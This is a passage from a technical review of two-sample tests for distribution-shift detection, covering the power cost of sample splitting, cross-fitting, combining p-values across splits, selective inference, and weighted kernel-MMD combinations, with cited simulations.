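| 10% | 20% | 10.0 | 28% | 2.4 |

Alibi Detect tests on 25% of the data by default. This split is therefore tolerable if the detector is hard to train, but otherwise it wastes data that could be used for testing.

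### Splitting without permutations

Averages over all pairs of observations are U-statistics, and Kim and Ramdas call the split version a cross U-statistic. They introduced it because the threshold for the full-sample average is hard to set. When there is no shift, that average behaves like a weighted sum of chi-squared variables in low dimension and often like a normal variable in high dimension, and with 100 observations of 20 measurements it is unclear which approximation to use. The cross U-statistic divided by its estimated standard error is approximately standard normal in any dimension, because once the training part has fixed w, the central limit theorem applies as it does to the witness test. Under a mild condition on the tails of the data, the error of this approximation shrinks as one over the square root of the number of held-out observations, however many measurements there are.

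Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, applied the idea to the MMD. Their cross-MMD test splits each sample in half and uses the second halves to score the first:

1. Score each observation v in the first halves with the witness function estimated from the second halves:

$$U(v)=\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i}k(v,x_i)-\frac1{m_2}\sum_{j}k(v,y_j).$$

2. Subtract the mean score of the new observations in the first half from that of the reference observations.
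3. Divide by the standard error, √(s_X²/n₁ + s_Y²/m₁), where s_X² and s_Y² are the variances of the two groups of scores and n₁ and m₁ are the group sizes.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is at least 1.645.

The usual MMD test with 200 shuffles computes its statistic 201 times, whereas the cross-MMD test computes its own once. The normal threshold is only approximate in small samples. An analyst who wants exact control can instead shuffle the labels of the first-half scores, which also takes little computation. The cross-MMD therefore saves computation mainly compared with the full-sample MMD.

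Other fast versions of the MMD lose more power. One common version divides the data into blocks, computes the MMD within each block and averages the results. Small blocks leave out most of the pairs of observations, and the loss of power grows with the sample size. Kübler and colleagues used the extreme case, a quick estimate with groups of four observations. Shekhar and colleagues compared the methods on normal data with 10, 100 and 500 dimensions and 200 observations per sample. The cross-MMD did slightly worse than the full MMD and much better than the block versions.

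They also proposed a way to predict the power of the full permutation test from the power ρ of the cross-MMD test:

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,(\Phi^{-1}(\rho)+1.645)-1.645\big).$$

This undoes the division by √2, so when the cross-MMD test has 55% power, the formula predicts 80% power for the full-sample test. The formula is a heuristic borrowed from the results for normal means and covariances, but it closely matched the measured power in their simulations of mean shifts. It is not known whether a test can have the same null distribution in every dimension without losing the factor of √2. Kim and Ramdas report that they tried to remove the factor and failed.

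### How much to hold out

Most detectors fall between a fixed statistic and a direction that is nearly all noise. The calculation for a mean shift extends to this middle ground if the length of w includes μ as well as the noise. Let r = n|μ|²/d, which compares the strength of the shift with the number of directions the detector must search. The noncentrality becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda n}\,|\mu|}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1}{(1-\lambda)r}}},$$

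and the training share that maximises it is

$$1-\lambda=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+r}}.$$

The best training share is about one half when r is close to zero, and it shrinks towards zero as r grows. For example, if an analyst who knew the true direction of the shift would get a noncentrality of 4 from the full sample, the best training share is about 25% with 2 directions, 34% with 6 and 48% with 100. These figures are rough when d is small, and the analyst cannot compute them in practice because r depends on the unknown shift.

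Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. In one of them, the two distributions were normal with different variances, and the training part of the data was used to choose the weights for a set of one, two or six kernels. With one kernel there was nothing to learn, and the test missed more shifts as more data went to training. With two kernels, more training data still meant more missed shifts, but the differences were smaller. With six kernels, the test did badly when either 10% or 80% of the data went to training, and it did best with a share in between. The researchers concluded that no split is best in general, which was part of their argument for a corrected test that uses all the data for both training and testing.

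However, a moderate error in the split ratio reduces power only slightly. Kim and colleagues varied the training share for a linear classifier on 200 reference and 200 new observations with 200 measurements each. In the harder of two settings, power never exceeded 22%. In the easier one, training on 10% of the data gave 44% power, 30% gave 69%, 50% gave 72%, 70% gave 60% and 90% gave 30%. The theory predicts a symmetric curve, but power fell more when too little data was left for the test than when too little was used for training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the normal approximation fails at the extremes, where one part of the data is very small. At a training share of 90%, the test had only 20 observations from each sample.

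Some test settings can be selected with very little data. *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) covers tests of whether a statistical model has the right form, and by default uses 15% of the data to select the test's settings. In one experiment, the test always used 400 observations, while the number used for selection varied from 400 down to 44. Power against fixed departures from the model hardly changed, so most of the observations in the larger selection samples would have been more useful in the test. False alarm rates stayed between 3.8% and 6.9%, within simulation error of the nominal 5%.

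Simulation can also guide the choice of split ratio. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) describes a procedure that measures power on artificial data sets for every test share from 1% to 99%, then applies the best share to the real data. An analyst could do the same for a shift detector by adding plausible shifts to spare reference data. No ratio helps much when the new sample is tiny. As *LOTTERY* (2026) notes, splitting then leaves too few new observations for training and for testing.

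### Reducing scores to right or wrong answers

A simple case shows how much power a test loses by using accuracy instead of the classifier's scores. Suppose the held-out scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both samples and means a small distance Δ apart. A test that compares mean scores has a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to Δ. With a cut-off halfway between the means, the share of observations above it differs between the samples by about 0.399Δ, where 0.399 is the height of the normal density at its centre. Each above-or-below result has a standard deviation of one half, so the ratio is now proportional to 0.399Δ/0.5. Thresholding therefore multiplies the noncentrality by √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

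Kim and colleagues worked out the combined cost of splitting and thresholding for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that draws its boundary from the difference between the two sample means. They compared its held-out accuracy with Hotelling's test, a multivariate version of the t-test that uses all the data to measure the distance between the means. For samples of equal size, an even split and a weak shift in high dimension, the asymptotic relative efficiency was

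$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\times\sqrt{\frac2\pi}=\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\approx0.564.$$

The first factor, 1.41, comes from splitting and the second, 1.25, from thresholding. Together they mean that the accuracy test needs √π, or 1.77, times as much data as Hotelling's test. Kim and colleagues define efficiency as a ratio of sample sizes, which equals the ratio of noncentralities here only because both noncentralities are proportional to n. When Hotelling's test has 80% power, the accuracy test has about 40%. Kim and colleagues proved the result for a known covariance matrix, and found the same ratio when they compared a classifier that ignores correlations between measurements with a test that also ignores them.

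If the classifier is frozen in advance, noncentrality grows only as √n, so it takes more data to make up for the same loss. Thresholding alone then requires π/2, or about 1.57, times as many held-out observations. An analyst who also sets aside half the data for unnecessary training needs π times as much data in total.

In the easier simulation with 200 observations per sample, even the best possible classifier would be right only 68% of the time, and one trained on half the data is right about 58% of the time. Hotelling's test with a known covariance matrix has about 98% power on the full data. After an even split, comparing the mean held-out scores would give about 87% power. Thresholding the scores and counting correct answers gives about 72%, which agrees with the power that Kim and colleagues measured. In this example thresholding loses more power than splitting, and its loss is easier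 to avoid because the analyst already has the scores.

Thresholding loses less power when the scores have heavy tails. Extreme scores inflate the standard deviation of the mean score, but each counts as only one right or wrong answer in the accuracy. For a large family of symmetric distributions, the results of Kim and colleagues imply that the thresholding factor is twice the height of the standardised density at its centre. For a t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom this is 0.98, so accuracy loses almost no power relative to the mean score. Comparing the ranks of the held-out scores is a good compromise, because ranks limit the influence of extreme values but keep the order of the scores. On normal data with a fixed score, the t-test is only about 1.04 times as efficient as the rank-sum test.

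### Accuracy tests in small samples

That figure comes from *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* by Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), who asked whether neuroscientists and geneticists should use classifier accuracy to look for differences between groups. They simulated 40 observations of 23 measurements, divided between two groups, and compared accuracy tests with tests for a difference in means. All the tests used permutations and kept the false alarm rate at or below 5%. The tests for means were more powerful, most visibly for shifts of intermediate size. Their advantage shrank with heavy-tailed data and disappeared in some settings where the measurements were correlated and the shift lay in a direction with little variation.

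Rosenblatt and colleagues attribute the lower power of accuracy tests partly to the coarseness of accuracy, which makes thresholds stricter than necessary, especially in small samples. With 20 held-out observations, a binomial test at the 5% level requires at least 15 correct answers, which gives a false alarm rate of only 2.1%. But coarseness cannot have been the main cause in their simulations, because breaking ties at random, which brings the false alarm rate up to the full 5%, improved the accuracy tests only slightly. The other causes they list include inefficient use of the data in cross-validation and the choice of a mean shift as the target, which favours tests designed for means.

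They also analysed brain scans of about 200 people who had each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The test for means found 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. The accuracy test found 441, including 399 of the same regions. Nobody knows which regions truly differ, but both analyses used the same permutation scheme and the same limit on false discoveries, so the gap probably reflects a difference in power. The paper's theoretical estimate that an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as much data is out of date, because it relied on an early version of the work by Kim and colleagues. The final version of that work gives 1.77.

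A test for means cannot detect a shift that leaves the means unchanged, so it is not the better shift detector in general. Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the analyst can say what kind of difference matters. For abundant, structured data such as images, where the difference is hard to specify, they recommend a flexible classifier.

### What accuracy can still achieve

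Theory also limits how much power thresholding can lose. In *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) studied the minimax sample size. This is the smallest number of observations with which some test can keep both kinds of error below a chosen level for every pair of distributions in a class that are at least a given distance apart. They found that accuracy tests with an even split reach this size, up to a constant factor, for two-sample testing in all the classes they studied. They had expected yes-or-no outputs to waste too much information.

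One of these classes consists of distributions over k symbols. The classifier that achieves the result assigns each symbol to whichever sample contained it more often in the training half, and tosses a coin for ties. The result of Gerber and colleagues rules out a penalty that keeps growing as the shift becomes harder to detect. In some related problems, such as comparing data with a known distribution over very many symbols, the best accuracy tests they found need extra logarithmic factors. Even a constant factor, such as the 1.77 of Kim and colleagues, can still matter a great deal to someone with a fixed amount of data.

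They also found that the most accurate classifier is not always the best one for testing. For a given sample size, power depends on the difference between the shares of the two samples that the classifier labels "new", relative to the variability of those shares. Suppose one classifier labels 51% of new observations and 49% of reference observations "new", while another labels 3% and 1%. Both are right 51% of the time when the classes have equal weight, but a share near 50% varies far more from sample to sample than one near 2%. For 80% power, the first classifier needs about 7,700 held-out observations from each sample, and the second needs about 600. Ordinary training minimises classification errors, so it does not favour the second classifier.

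## Can every observation be used for both training and testing by rotating the split?

Cross-fitting reduces the cost of sample splitting by using every observation for both training and testing, though no detector scores an observation it has trained on:

1. Divide the reference sample at random into K folds (parts of equal size), and do the same with the new sample. K is usually 5 or 10.
2. Leave out fold k of both samples and train a detector on the other K − 1 folds.
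3. Score the observations in fold k with this detector.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every fold, then pool the scores into one statistic, such as the overall accuracy or the difference between the two samples' mean scores.

With five-fold cross-fitting, each detector trains on 80% of the data and the statistic uses all of it. If the statistic needs no training, cross-fitting recovers all the power lost to splitting. For a weak mean shift in many dimensions, a single even split uses half of the pairs of observations, while cross-fitting with K folds uses every pair that lies in different folds, a fraction 1 − 1/K of the total. If the full-sample test has 80% power, a correctly calibrated cross-fitted test has 72% with five folds and 76% with ten. With two folds it has 55%, the same as a single even split, because both rotations use the same pairs.

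### Why the usual thresholds fail

If P = Q, the scores within one fold are independent given the other folds, just as after a single split, but scores in different folds are not independent. When observations i and j are in different folds, each is used to train the detector that scores the other. If both happen to deviate from the average in the same direction, each raises the other's score.

The simplest case has one measurement and two folds. Let a and b be the standardised differences in means in the two halves of the data, which are independent standard normal variables if there is no shift. Training on the first half fixes the direction, so the test on the second half gives b if a is positive and −b if a is negative. The reverse rotation gives a or −a, depending on the sign of b. Each result is standard normal, and if the two were independent, their sum divided by √2 would be standard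 normal as well. But the sum is |a| + |b| whenever a and b have the same sign, and −(|a| + |b|) otherwise. Divided by √2, it exceeds 1.645 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.9^2)=0.095,$$

so a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

More dimensions or more folds do not help. In high dimension, the variance of the pooled mean score is twice what it would be if the scores were independent, whatever the number of folds, and the false alarm rate is about 12%. A binomial test also gives too many false alarms. If the analyst pairs each new observation with a reference observation and counts how often the new one scores higher, the count has about 1.64 times the binomial variance, and the false alarm rate is about 10%.

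These figures are for a detector that learns a difference in means, and other learners will give different ones. If the statistics from K folds have pairwise correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (K − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Guo and Shah (2023), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, measured the excess, (K − 1)r, for a treatment effect estimated with random forests. With 500 observations and two folds, the excess was 0.46, and nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 86% of the time. With 2,000 observations and five folds, the excess was 0.14 and coverage was 92%.

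One solution is to repeat the whole cross-validation for each permutation by shuffling the labels, retraining all K detectors and recomputing the pooled statistic. Shuffling the labels of the stored scores is not enough, because the detectors learned from the original labels. Repeating the whole procedure makes the test valid for any learner and any sample size, but with five folds, 199 shuffles and the run on the original labels require 1,000 training runs in total.

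### Stable training procedures

The alternative is a central limit theorem for cross-validation, which Chen and Lei take from *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025). It needs only K training runs, but the training procedure has to be stable, meaning that replacing one training observation barely changes the detector. Let g be the detector trained on n observations, and let g⁽ⁱ⁾ be the detector after a fresh draw has replaced observation i. For a new observation Z, the condition is

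$$\sqrt{E\big[(g(Z)-g^{(i)}(Z))^2\big]}\;\ll\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where ≪ means that the ratio of the left side to the right side goes to zero as n grows. To define σ, take the score that an observation would get on average over all possible training sets. σ is the standard deviation of this average score from one observation to another. Under this condition, the pooled scores vary mainly because the scored observations differ, and hardly because the detectors do. The ordinary normal threshold is then correct in large samples. With 400 training observations, the typical change in a score would have to be well below 0.05σ. An analyst can estimate the change by replacing single observations and retraining.

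Chen and Lei point out that in methods based on sample averages, each observation typically contributes at most on the order of 1/n, which is small enough. Logistic regression with a moderate number of features is a plausible example. A classifier that averages the labels of the k nearest training observations is a borderline case. Replacing one training observation affects a given score with probability about k/n and changes it by about 1/k, so the typical change is about 1/√(kn). This is too large for k = 1 but small enough if k grows with the sample. A single decision tree is unlikely to be stable enough, because one observation can change the first branching and everything below it, though averaging many trees helps. For a large neural network, stability depends on the details of training and can't be assumed.

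However, no learner that treats the two labels alike meets the condition when P = Q and the samples have equal size. Swapping the labels "reference" and "new" throughout the training data gives an equally likely training set, and the detector trained on it gives the opposite scores. Averaged over training sets, every observation therefore gets the same score, so σ is zero. This is why the mean-difference detector above raised too many false alarms. The theorem is useful when the null hypothesis allows some difference between P and Q, so the detector has something to learn. When the null hypothesis is no shift at all, it is safer to repeat the cross-validation in each permutation.

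*MATCH* (Cai, Guo and Hu, 2026) addresses a similar vanishing variance in tests of regression models. Its statistic compares the held-out losses of two models that coincide under the null hypothesis, so the leading term of the difference is zero. Multiplying the losses by independent random weights with mean 1 and variance 1/2 adds enough noise to give the statistic a normal limit. The paper proves that cross-fitting gives the test strictly higher power against small departures than a single split does. Whether random weights would work as well for shift detectors is an open question.

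### Testing a classifier's probabilities

Chen and Lei use cross-fitting to test whether outcomes drawn at random from a classifier's predicted class probabilities look like real outcomes. Accuracy does not measure this. Suppose there are two classes, each with a true probability of one half for every input. A classifier that correctly reports one half every time has an accuracy of 50%, but so does a badly wrong classifier that is always certain of the first class.

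The test needs n observations (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each observation, keep the input Xᵢ and draw an artificial outcome Y′ᵢ from the classifier's probabilities for that input. The pairs (Xᵢ, Y′ᵢ) form the second sample.
2. Label the real pairs 0 and the artificial pairs 1, and train a second classifier, the distinguisher g, to estimate the probability that a pair is artificial.
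3. On m real and m artificial pairs that g has not seen, compute the share of comparisons in which the real pair scores lower,

$$T=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf 1\{g(X_i,Y_i)<g(X_j,Y'_j)\},$$

breaking ties at random.

T is a rank-sum statistic that estimates the area under the ROC curve of the distinguisher g. This area is 0.5 if g separates the two samples no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The split version trains g on half of the observations and computes T on the other half. The cross-fitted version computes T on each of five folds, using a distinguisher trained on the other four, and averages the five values. An observation and its artificial twin always stay in the same fold.

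In Chen and Lei's test, both samples have the same inputs, so any difference between them must come from the outcomes. This also avoids a serious difficulty in testing whether outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in two populations whose input distributions may differ. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that if the inputs are continuous, no test that is valid for all such populations has more power than its false alarm rate, so a further assumption, such as smoothness, is needed.

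#### Allowing a small difference

No fitted classifier is perfect, so a test of exact equality will reject any classifier given enough data. Chen and Lei therefore use a tolerance null, which allows a difference up to a chosen δ. They define the separation ρ as the area under the ROC curve of the best possible distinguisher, minus one half. It ranges from 0 to 0.5. The null hypothesis is that ρ is below δ, and the cross-fitted test rejects it when

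$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(T-\tfrac12-\delta)}{\hat\sigma}>1.645,$$

where σ̂ comes from the variation of the ranks within each fold. The split version uses the number of held-out observations instead of n. A trained distinguisher cannot do better than the best possible one, so under the null hypothesis its true area is below ½ + δ, and a bad distinguisher again costs only power.

The analyst does not have to choose δ in advance, because the smallest δ that the test does not reject is a 95% lower confidence bound for the separation. For example, if T = 0.58, σ̂ = 0.4 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.08 − 1.645 × 0.4/√1000, or about 0.06. A shift detector can use the same null hypothesis and statistic, with the reference and new samples in place of the real and artificial pairs. Like the SHIFT framework, such a test must rely on a normal approximation instead of shuffled labels.

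#### Simulated false alarms and power

Chen and Lei simulated data with 200 features and two classes, and used logistic regression as the distinguisher. To measure false alarms, they evaluated a classifier with exactly the right probabilities in 500 trials per setting:

| Observations | False alarm rate, split | False alarm rate, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
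| 3,000 | 4.4% | 3.6% |

The standard error of each figure is about one percentage point, so all of them are compatible with 5%. Chen and Lei's stability assumption cannot explain the cross-fitted results, although they take those results as a sign that it holds. Their theorem requires σ to stay above a positive constant, but σ is zero here because the two distributions are identical. The good result may not carry over to other distinguishers. To test for exact equality, an analyst could instead swap Yᵢ and Y′ᵢ at random within each observation and retrain, which gives an exact permutation test. There is less to worry about with a positive δ, because a classifier with the right probabilities has an expected T of one half, well below the value at which the test rejects.

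To measure power, they tested a classifier with all its coefficients reversed, which has a separation of about 0.45. The test gets harder as δ approaches this value. The cross-fitted version was more powerful than the split version at all three sample sizes, and both did better than an earlier test called GRASP. Each power estimate comes from only 50 trials and can easily be off by several percentage points, but the ranking is what one would expect because cross-fitting provides more data for both training and testing. Power also depended on the distinguisher. When only five of the 200 features affected the outcome, a lasso distinguisher (a regression that sets most coefficients to zero) had clearly higher power than ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

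Chen and Lei also applied the cross-fitted test to classifiers of handwritten digits. A random forest and an XGBoost model both had an accuracy of 95%, but the lower bound on the separation was 0.12 for the forest and 0.014 for XGBoost, so the forest's probabilities were evidently much further from the truth. The small value for XGBoost is weaker evidence, because the distinguisher was also an XGBoost model and may miss the same patterns as the classifier.

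### When two splits disagree

An analyst can also repeat the single split many times with different random divisions. This addresses a second problem with splitting, the dependence of the result on chance. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann call this a "p-value lottery" in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008). Guo and Shah measured it for a test of whether a three-dimensional mean is zero. Two random even splits of the same data led to opposite conclusions in up to 30% of cases. When they averaged over 200 splits and used a suitable threshold, two runs disagreed less than 5% of the time.

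The p-values from different splits are dependent because they all come from the same data, and the analyst usually does not know how strong the dependence is. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. Three would raise an alarm at the 5% level and two would not. Several rules for combining the p-values are valid under any dependence.

- **Twice the average.** The average is 0.064, so the combined p-value is 0.128. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, even if the p-values are exchangeable.
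- **Twice the median.** The median is 0.03, so the combined p-value is 0.06.
- **The quantile rule.** Meinshausen and colleagues generalise the median rule to any quantile γ chosen in advance. The combined p-value is the γ-quantile of the p-values divided by γ.

The quantile rule rejects only if at least a share γ of the splits have p-values of αγ or less. When there is no shift, each split has such a p-value with probability at most αγ, so the expected share is at most αγ. By Markov's inequality, the share reaches γ with probability at most αγ/γ = α, so the rule's false positive rate is at most α.

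Trying several values of γ and keeping the best selects on the data again. Meinshausen and colleagues allow a search over all γ above 0.05 if the analyst multiplies the best result by 1 − ln 0.05, or about 4. In the example, the best quantile gives 0.05, so the combined p-value is 0.20. Meinshausen and colleagues developed the rule to select variables in regression, but *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) describes it as a general principle for dependent p-values, and *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) uses it to compare two samples.

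These rules are stable but can be very conservative. For a weak mean shift in high dimension, the statistics from two random even splits have a correlation of one half, because the splits have half of their cross-pairs in common. The following figures assume a very large number of splits and a shift that the full-sample test detects with 80% power:

| Method at the 5% level | False alarm rate | Power |
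|---|---|---|
| One split | 5% | 55% |
| Twice the average p-value | 0.03% | 18% |
| Twice the median p-value | 0.3% | 39% |
| Best quantile above 0.05, times 4 | 0.2% | 33% |
| Average statistic with its exact threshold | 5% | 80% |

All three rules detect fewer shifts than a single split. Averaging the statistic over many splits recovers all the lost power, because every pair of observations then contributes equally, but the right threshold for the average is hard to find. Using the usual threshold of 1.645 can double the false alarm rate in the worst case, even though each split's statistic is standard normal.

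### Estimating the threshold from subsamples

Guo and Shah estimate the threshold from the data with a method they call rank-transformed subsampling:

1. Compute the statistic for L random splits of the full data and average the results.
2. Draw B subsamples of size m = n/ln n, rounded down. On each, compute the statistic for L random splits. This gives a table with B rows and L columns.
3. Rank all BL entries, and replace each with the standard normal quantile at (rank − ½)/(BL).
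4. Average each row. The 95th percentile of the row averages is the threshold for the average from step 1.

The subsamples show how strongly the splits depend on each other. But a shift also makes the subsample statistics larger, which would raise the threshold and reduce power. Replacing the values with normal quantiles removes this effect because it gives them the distribution they would have without a shift. It also keeps their order, which preserves most of the dependence. In the simulations of the three-dimensional mean, the test kept the 5% level and had almost the same power as a test that used the exact threshold.

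The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. With 1,000 observations, each subsample has 144 observations, and the recommended settings give 600 subsamples. Fifty splits per subsample then require 30,000 training runs. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, these take as long as about 4,300 runs on the full data. Repeating all 50 splits in each of 199 permutations would take 10,000 full-data runs, but would give an exact test of P = Q.

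The guarantee for rank-transformed subsampling holds only in large samples, and it assumes that the splits depend on each other in the same way in a subsample as in the full data. This assumption is doubtful for a neural network, which may learn nothing from the 72 observations in half a subsample. The method also works when labels are not exchangeable, provided that the null distribution for a single split is known from theory, and it can correct for the correlation between the folds of a cross-fit. In the treatment-effect experiment with 500 observations and two folds, it raised the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals from 86% to 94% but made them about 40% wider.

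## Can the rejection threshold be corrected for the selection instead?

Selective inference uses all the data both to choose a statistic and to test it, and adjusts the rejection threshold to correct for this double use. The usual null distribution of a statistic covers every data set that could arise without a shift. Selective inference restricts this distribution to the data sets that would have led the analyst to choose the same statistic. If the false alarm rate within this restricted set is at most α for every statistic the analyst might choose, the overall rate is also at most α.

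As Neufeld, Perry and Witten explain in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), sample splitting follows the same logic but conditions on the whole training part. Selective inference conditions on less, so the test can still use any information that the choice did not use up. But the analyst must state the selection rule exactly and work out a new null distribution for it, so this method cannot correct for a choice made by looking informally at some plots.

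### The polyhedral lemma

For normally distributed statistics, the conditional distribution has a simple form. Jason Lee, Dennis Sun and colleagues derived it in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), and their result is known as the polyhedral lemma. Let τ be a vector of jointly normal statistics with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Suppose the analyst makes a particular choice exactly when some linear inequalities Aτ ≤ b hold, and then tests the weighted sum ηᵀτ. Split τ into two parts:

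$$\tau=c\,(\eta^\top\tau)+z,\qquad c=\frac{\Sigma\eta}{\eta^\top\Sigma\eta}.$$

The remainder z is uncorrelated with ηᵀτ, and for jointly normal variables this makes the two independent. Now hold z at its observed value and let ηᵀτ vary. The vector τ moves along a straight line, and each inequality cuts off one end of the line. What remains is an interval with the endpoints

$$V^-=\max_{j:(Ac)_j<0}\frac{b_j-(Az)_j}{(Ac)_j},\qquad V^+=\min_{j:(Ac)_j>0}\frac{b_j-(Az)_j}{(Ac)_j}.$$

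Given the choice and z, the statistic ηᵀτ therefore has a normal distribution with mean ηᵀμ and variance ηᵀΣη, truncated to [V⁻, V⁺]. If several sets of inequalities lead to the same choice, the truncation region is a union of intervals.

Picking the largest of several statistics fits this form. Suppose each statistic has variance 1 and the analyst picks τᵤ. The inequalities are τⱼ ≤ τᵤ for every other j. They set no upper limit, and the lower limit is

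$$V^-=\max_{j\ne u}\frac{\tau_j-\rho_j\tau_u}{1-\rho_j},$$

where ρⱼ is the correlation between τⱼ and τᵤ. For uncorrelated statistics, V⁻ is simply the value of the runner-up. The selective p-value is

$$p=\frac{1-\Phi(\tau_u)}{1-\Phi(V^-)}.$$

If two uncorrelated statistics have the values 2.1 and 1.5, the naive p-value for the larger one is 1 − Φ(2.1), or 0.018. Dividing this by the probability of exceeding 1.5, which is 0.067, gives a selective p-value of 0.27. If the smaller statistic were −0.5 instead, the selective p-value would be 0.026, close to the naive one.

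The selective p-value changes if the statistics are correlated. If 2.1 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.8, V⁻ is −0.9 and the selective p-value is 0.022. Strongly correlated statistics seldom differ by as much as 0.6, so 2.1 is well ahead of 1.5.

### Why a close runner-up destroys power

An analyst who picks the larger of two statistics can also correct for the selection by comparing that statistic with the null distribution of the maximum, without conditioning on which of the two was larger. For the values 2.1 and 1.5, the p-value is then 1 − Φ(2.1)², or 0.035, compared with 0.27 for the selective test.

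The selective test treats the runner-up's value as fixed and rejects only if the winner is far enough above it. At the 5% level, the winner must exceed 1.96 when the runner-up is 0, 2.71 when it is 1.5 and 3.05 when it is 2. The test can therefore fail to reject even when both statistics are large. With values of 3.5 and 3.0, each statistic alone would have a p-value below 0.003, but the selective p-value is 0.17.

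The following table shows how this affects power with two uncorrelated normal statistics, the first of which has 80% power if the analyst chooses it in advance.

| Test at the 5% level | Second statistic is insensitive to the shift | Second statistic is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| First statistic, chosen in advance | 80% | 80% |
| Larger statistic, selective threshold | 66% | 44% |
| Larger statistic, threshold for the maximum | 71% | 91% |
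| Choice on 10% of the data, test on 90% | 56% | 76% |

Adding a second good statistic nearly halves the power of the selective test, because the two statistics will often be close in value. The same addition increases the power of the test based on the maximum.

The selective test loses power because it guarantees more than a shift detector needs. It limits the false alarm rate separately for each possible winner, but the null hypothesis P = Q is the same whichever statistic wins, so limiting the overall rate is enough. The stronger, conditional guarantee matters when the winner determines what the analyst will claim. Neufeld and colleagues simulated several candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and computed 90% confidence intervals with a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The interval for the apparent winner contained its true effect in 98% of all data sets, but in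 only 81% of those where the wrong candidate won. They prefer the conditional guarantee for this reason, though they concede that it can eliminate virtually all power. They also cite a proof that selective confidence intervals can be infinitely wide on average.

One remedy is to make the choice less dependent on the exact values. In data carving, the analyst chooses on part of the data and tests on all of it, conditioning on the choice. This is more powerful than ordinary splitting but often hard to compute. In randomised selective inference, the analyst adds noise to the statistics before choosing and then tests the original values. If the analyst in the example above adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both 2.1 and 1.5, and the first is still larger, the selective p-value falls from 0.27 to 0.14. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls to 0.07. The noise leads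 the analyst to choose the smaller statistic with a probability of about 20% in the first case and 34% in the second.

### Combining kernels instead of picking one

Kübler and colleagues avoid most of the loss by testing the best weighted combination of several kernel statistics instead of the best single one. They compute the quick MMD estimate for each of d kernels. After multiplication by the square root of the number of four-observation groups, these estimates form an approximately normal vector τ. Its covariance matrix Σ comes from the same data. For a vector of weights β, the standardised combination is

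$$\tau_\beta=\frac{\beta^\top\tau}{\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}}.$$

If any weights are allowed, the maximum follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom described earlier, and a threshold from that distribution gives the classical Wald test. This test is valid but spends power on impossible alternatives. The true squared MMD is never negative, so a strongly negative estimate cannot be evidence of a shift. If μ contains the true values, the ideal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying them by Σ gives a vector proportional to μ, which has no negative entries. The test therefore considers only weights for which Σβ has no negative entries:

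1. Compute τ and Σ from all the data.
2. Find the weights β that maximise the standardised combination, subject to Σβ ≥ 0.
3. Find the active set, meaning the entries of Σβ that are not zero, and count them. Call this number l.
4. Reject if the maximum exceeds the threshold

$$t_\alpha=\begin{cases}\Phi^{-1}\big((1-\alpha)(1-\Phi(V^-))+\Phi(V^-)\big)&\text{if }l=1,\\[2pt]F_{\chi_l}^{-1}(1-\alpha)&\text{if }l\ge2.\end{cases}$$

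Here F is the distribution function of a chi variable with l degrees of freedom. V⁻ comes from the polyhedral lemma, applied to Σ⁻¹τ instead of τ.

For two uncorrelated statistics of variance 1, the formula can be explained geometrically by treating their values as a point in the plane. If both values are positive, the best combination has the same direction as the point, and the statistic is the point's distance from the origin. Whether both values are positive depends only on the point's direction. For independent standard normal variables, direction and distance are independent, so conditioning on the active set does not change the distribution of the distance. The distance follows a chi distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a 5% threshold of 2.45. If one value is negative, only the other is active, and it follows a normal distribution truncated at the negative value.

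For the values 2.1 and 1.5, the distance is 2.58 and the p-value is 0.036, almost the same as for the maximum. With a runner-up of −0.5, the p-value is 0.026. The Wald test gives 0.097 here because the negative value adds to both the observed distance and the distance it must exceed by chance. Close runners-up are not a problem for the combined test. When only one entry is active, V⁻ is never positive, so the 5% threshold lies between 1.645 and 1.96. In the setting of the power table, the combined test has about 68% power if the second statistic is insensitive and 90% if it is as sensitive as the first.

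### Does it beat every split?

Kübler and colleagues compared the combined test with the Wald test, with several splits and with the uncorrected method. They used three pairs of distributions:

- one-dimensional normal distributions with different variances
- images of handwritten digits, reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with all digits in one sample and only odd digits in the other
- mixtures of nine two-dimensional normal distributions on a grid, elongated in one direction in the first sample and in the other direction in the second.

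For each pair, the experiments used one kernel (a Gaussian with the median bandwidth), two kernels (the same Gaussian and a linear kernel) and the full set of six. Each error rate came from 5,000 trials. In every setting, no other valid test missed fewer shifts than the combined test. The split tests used the same constraint on the weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of splitting.

In the experiment on distributions with the same first three moments, adding the fourth kernel, which could detect the shift, to the list of candidates helped every method. Adding the fifth kernel, which could not detect it, made them all somewhat worse.

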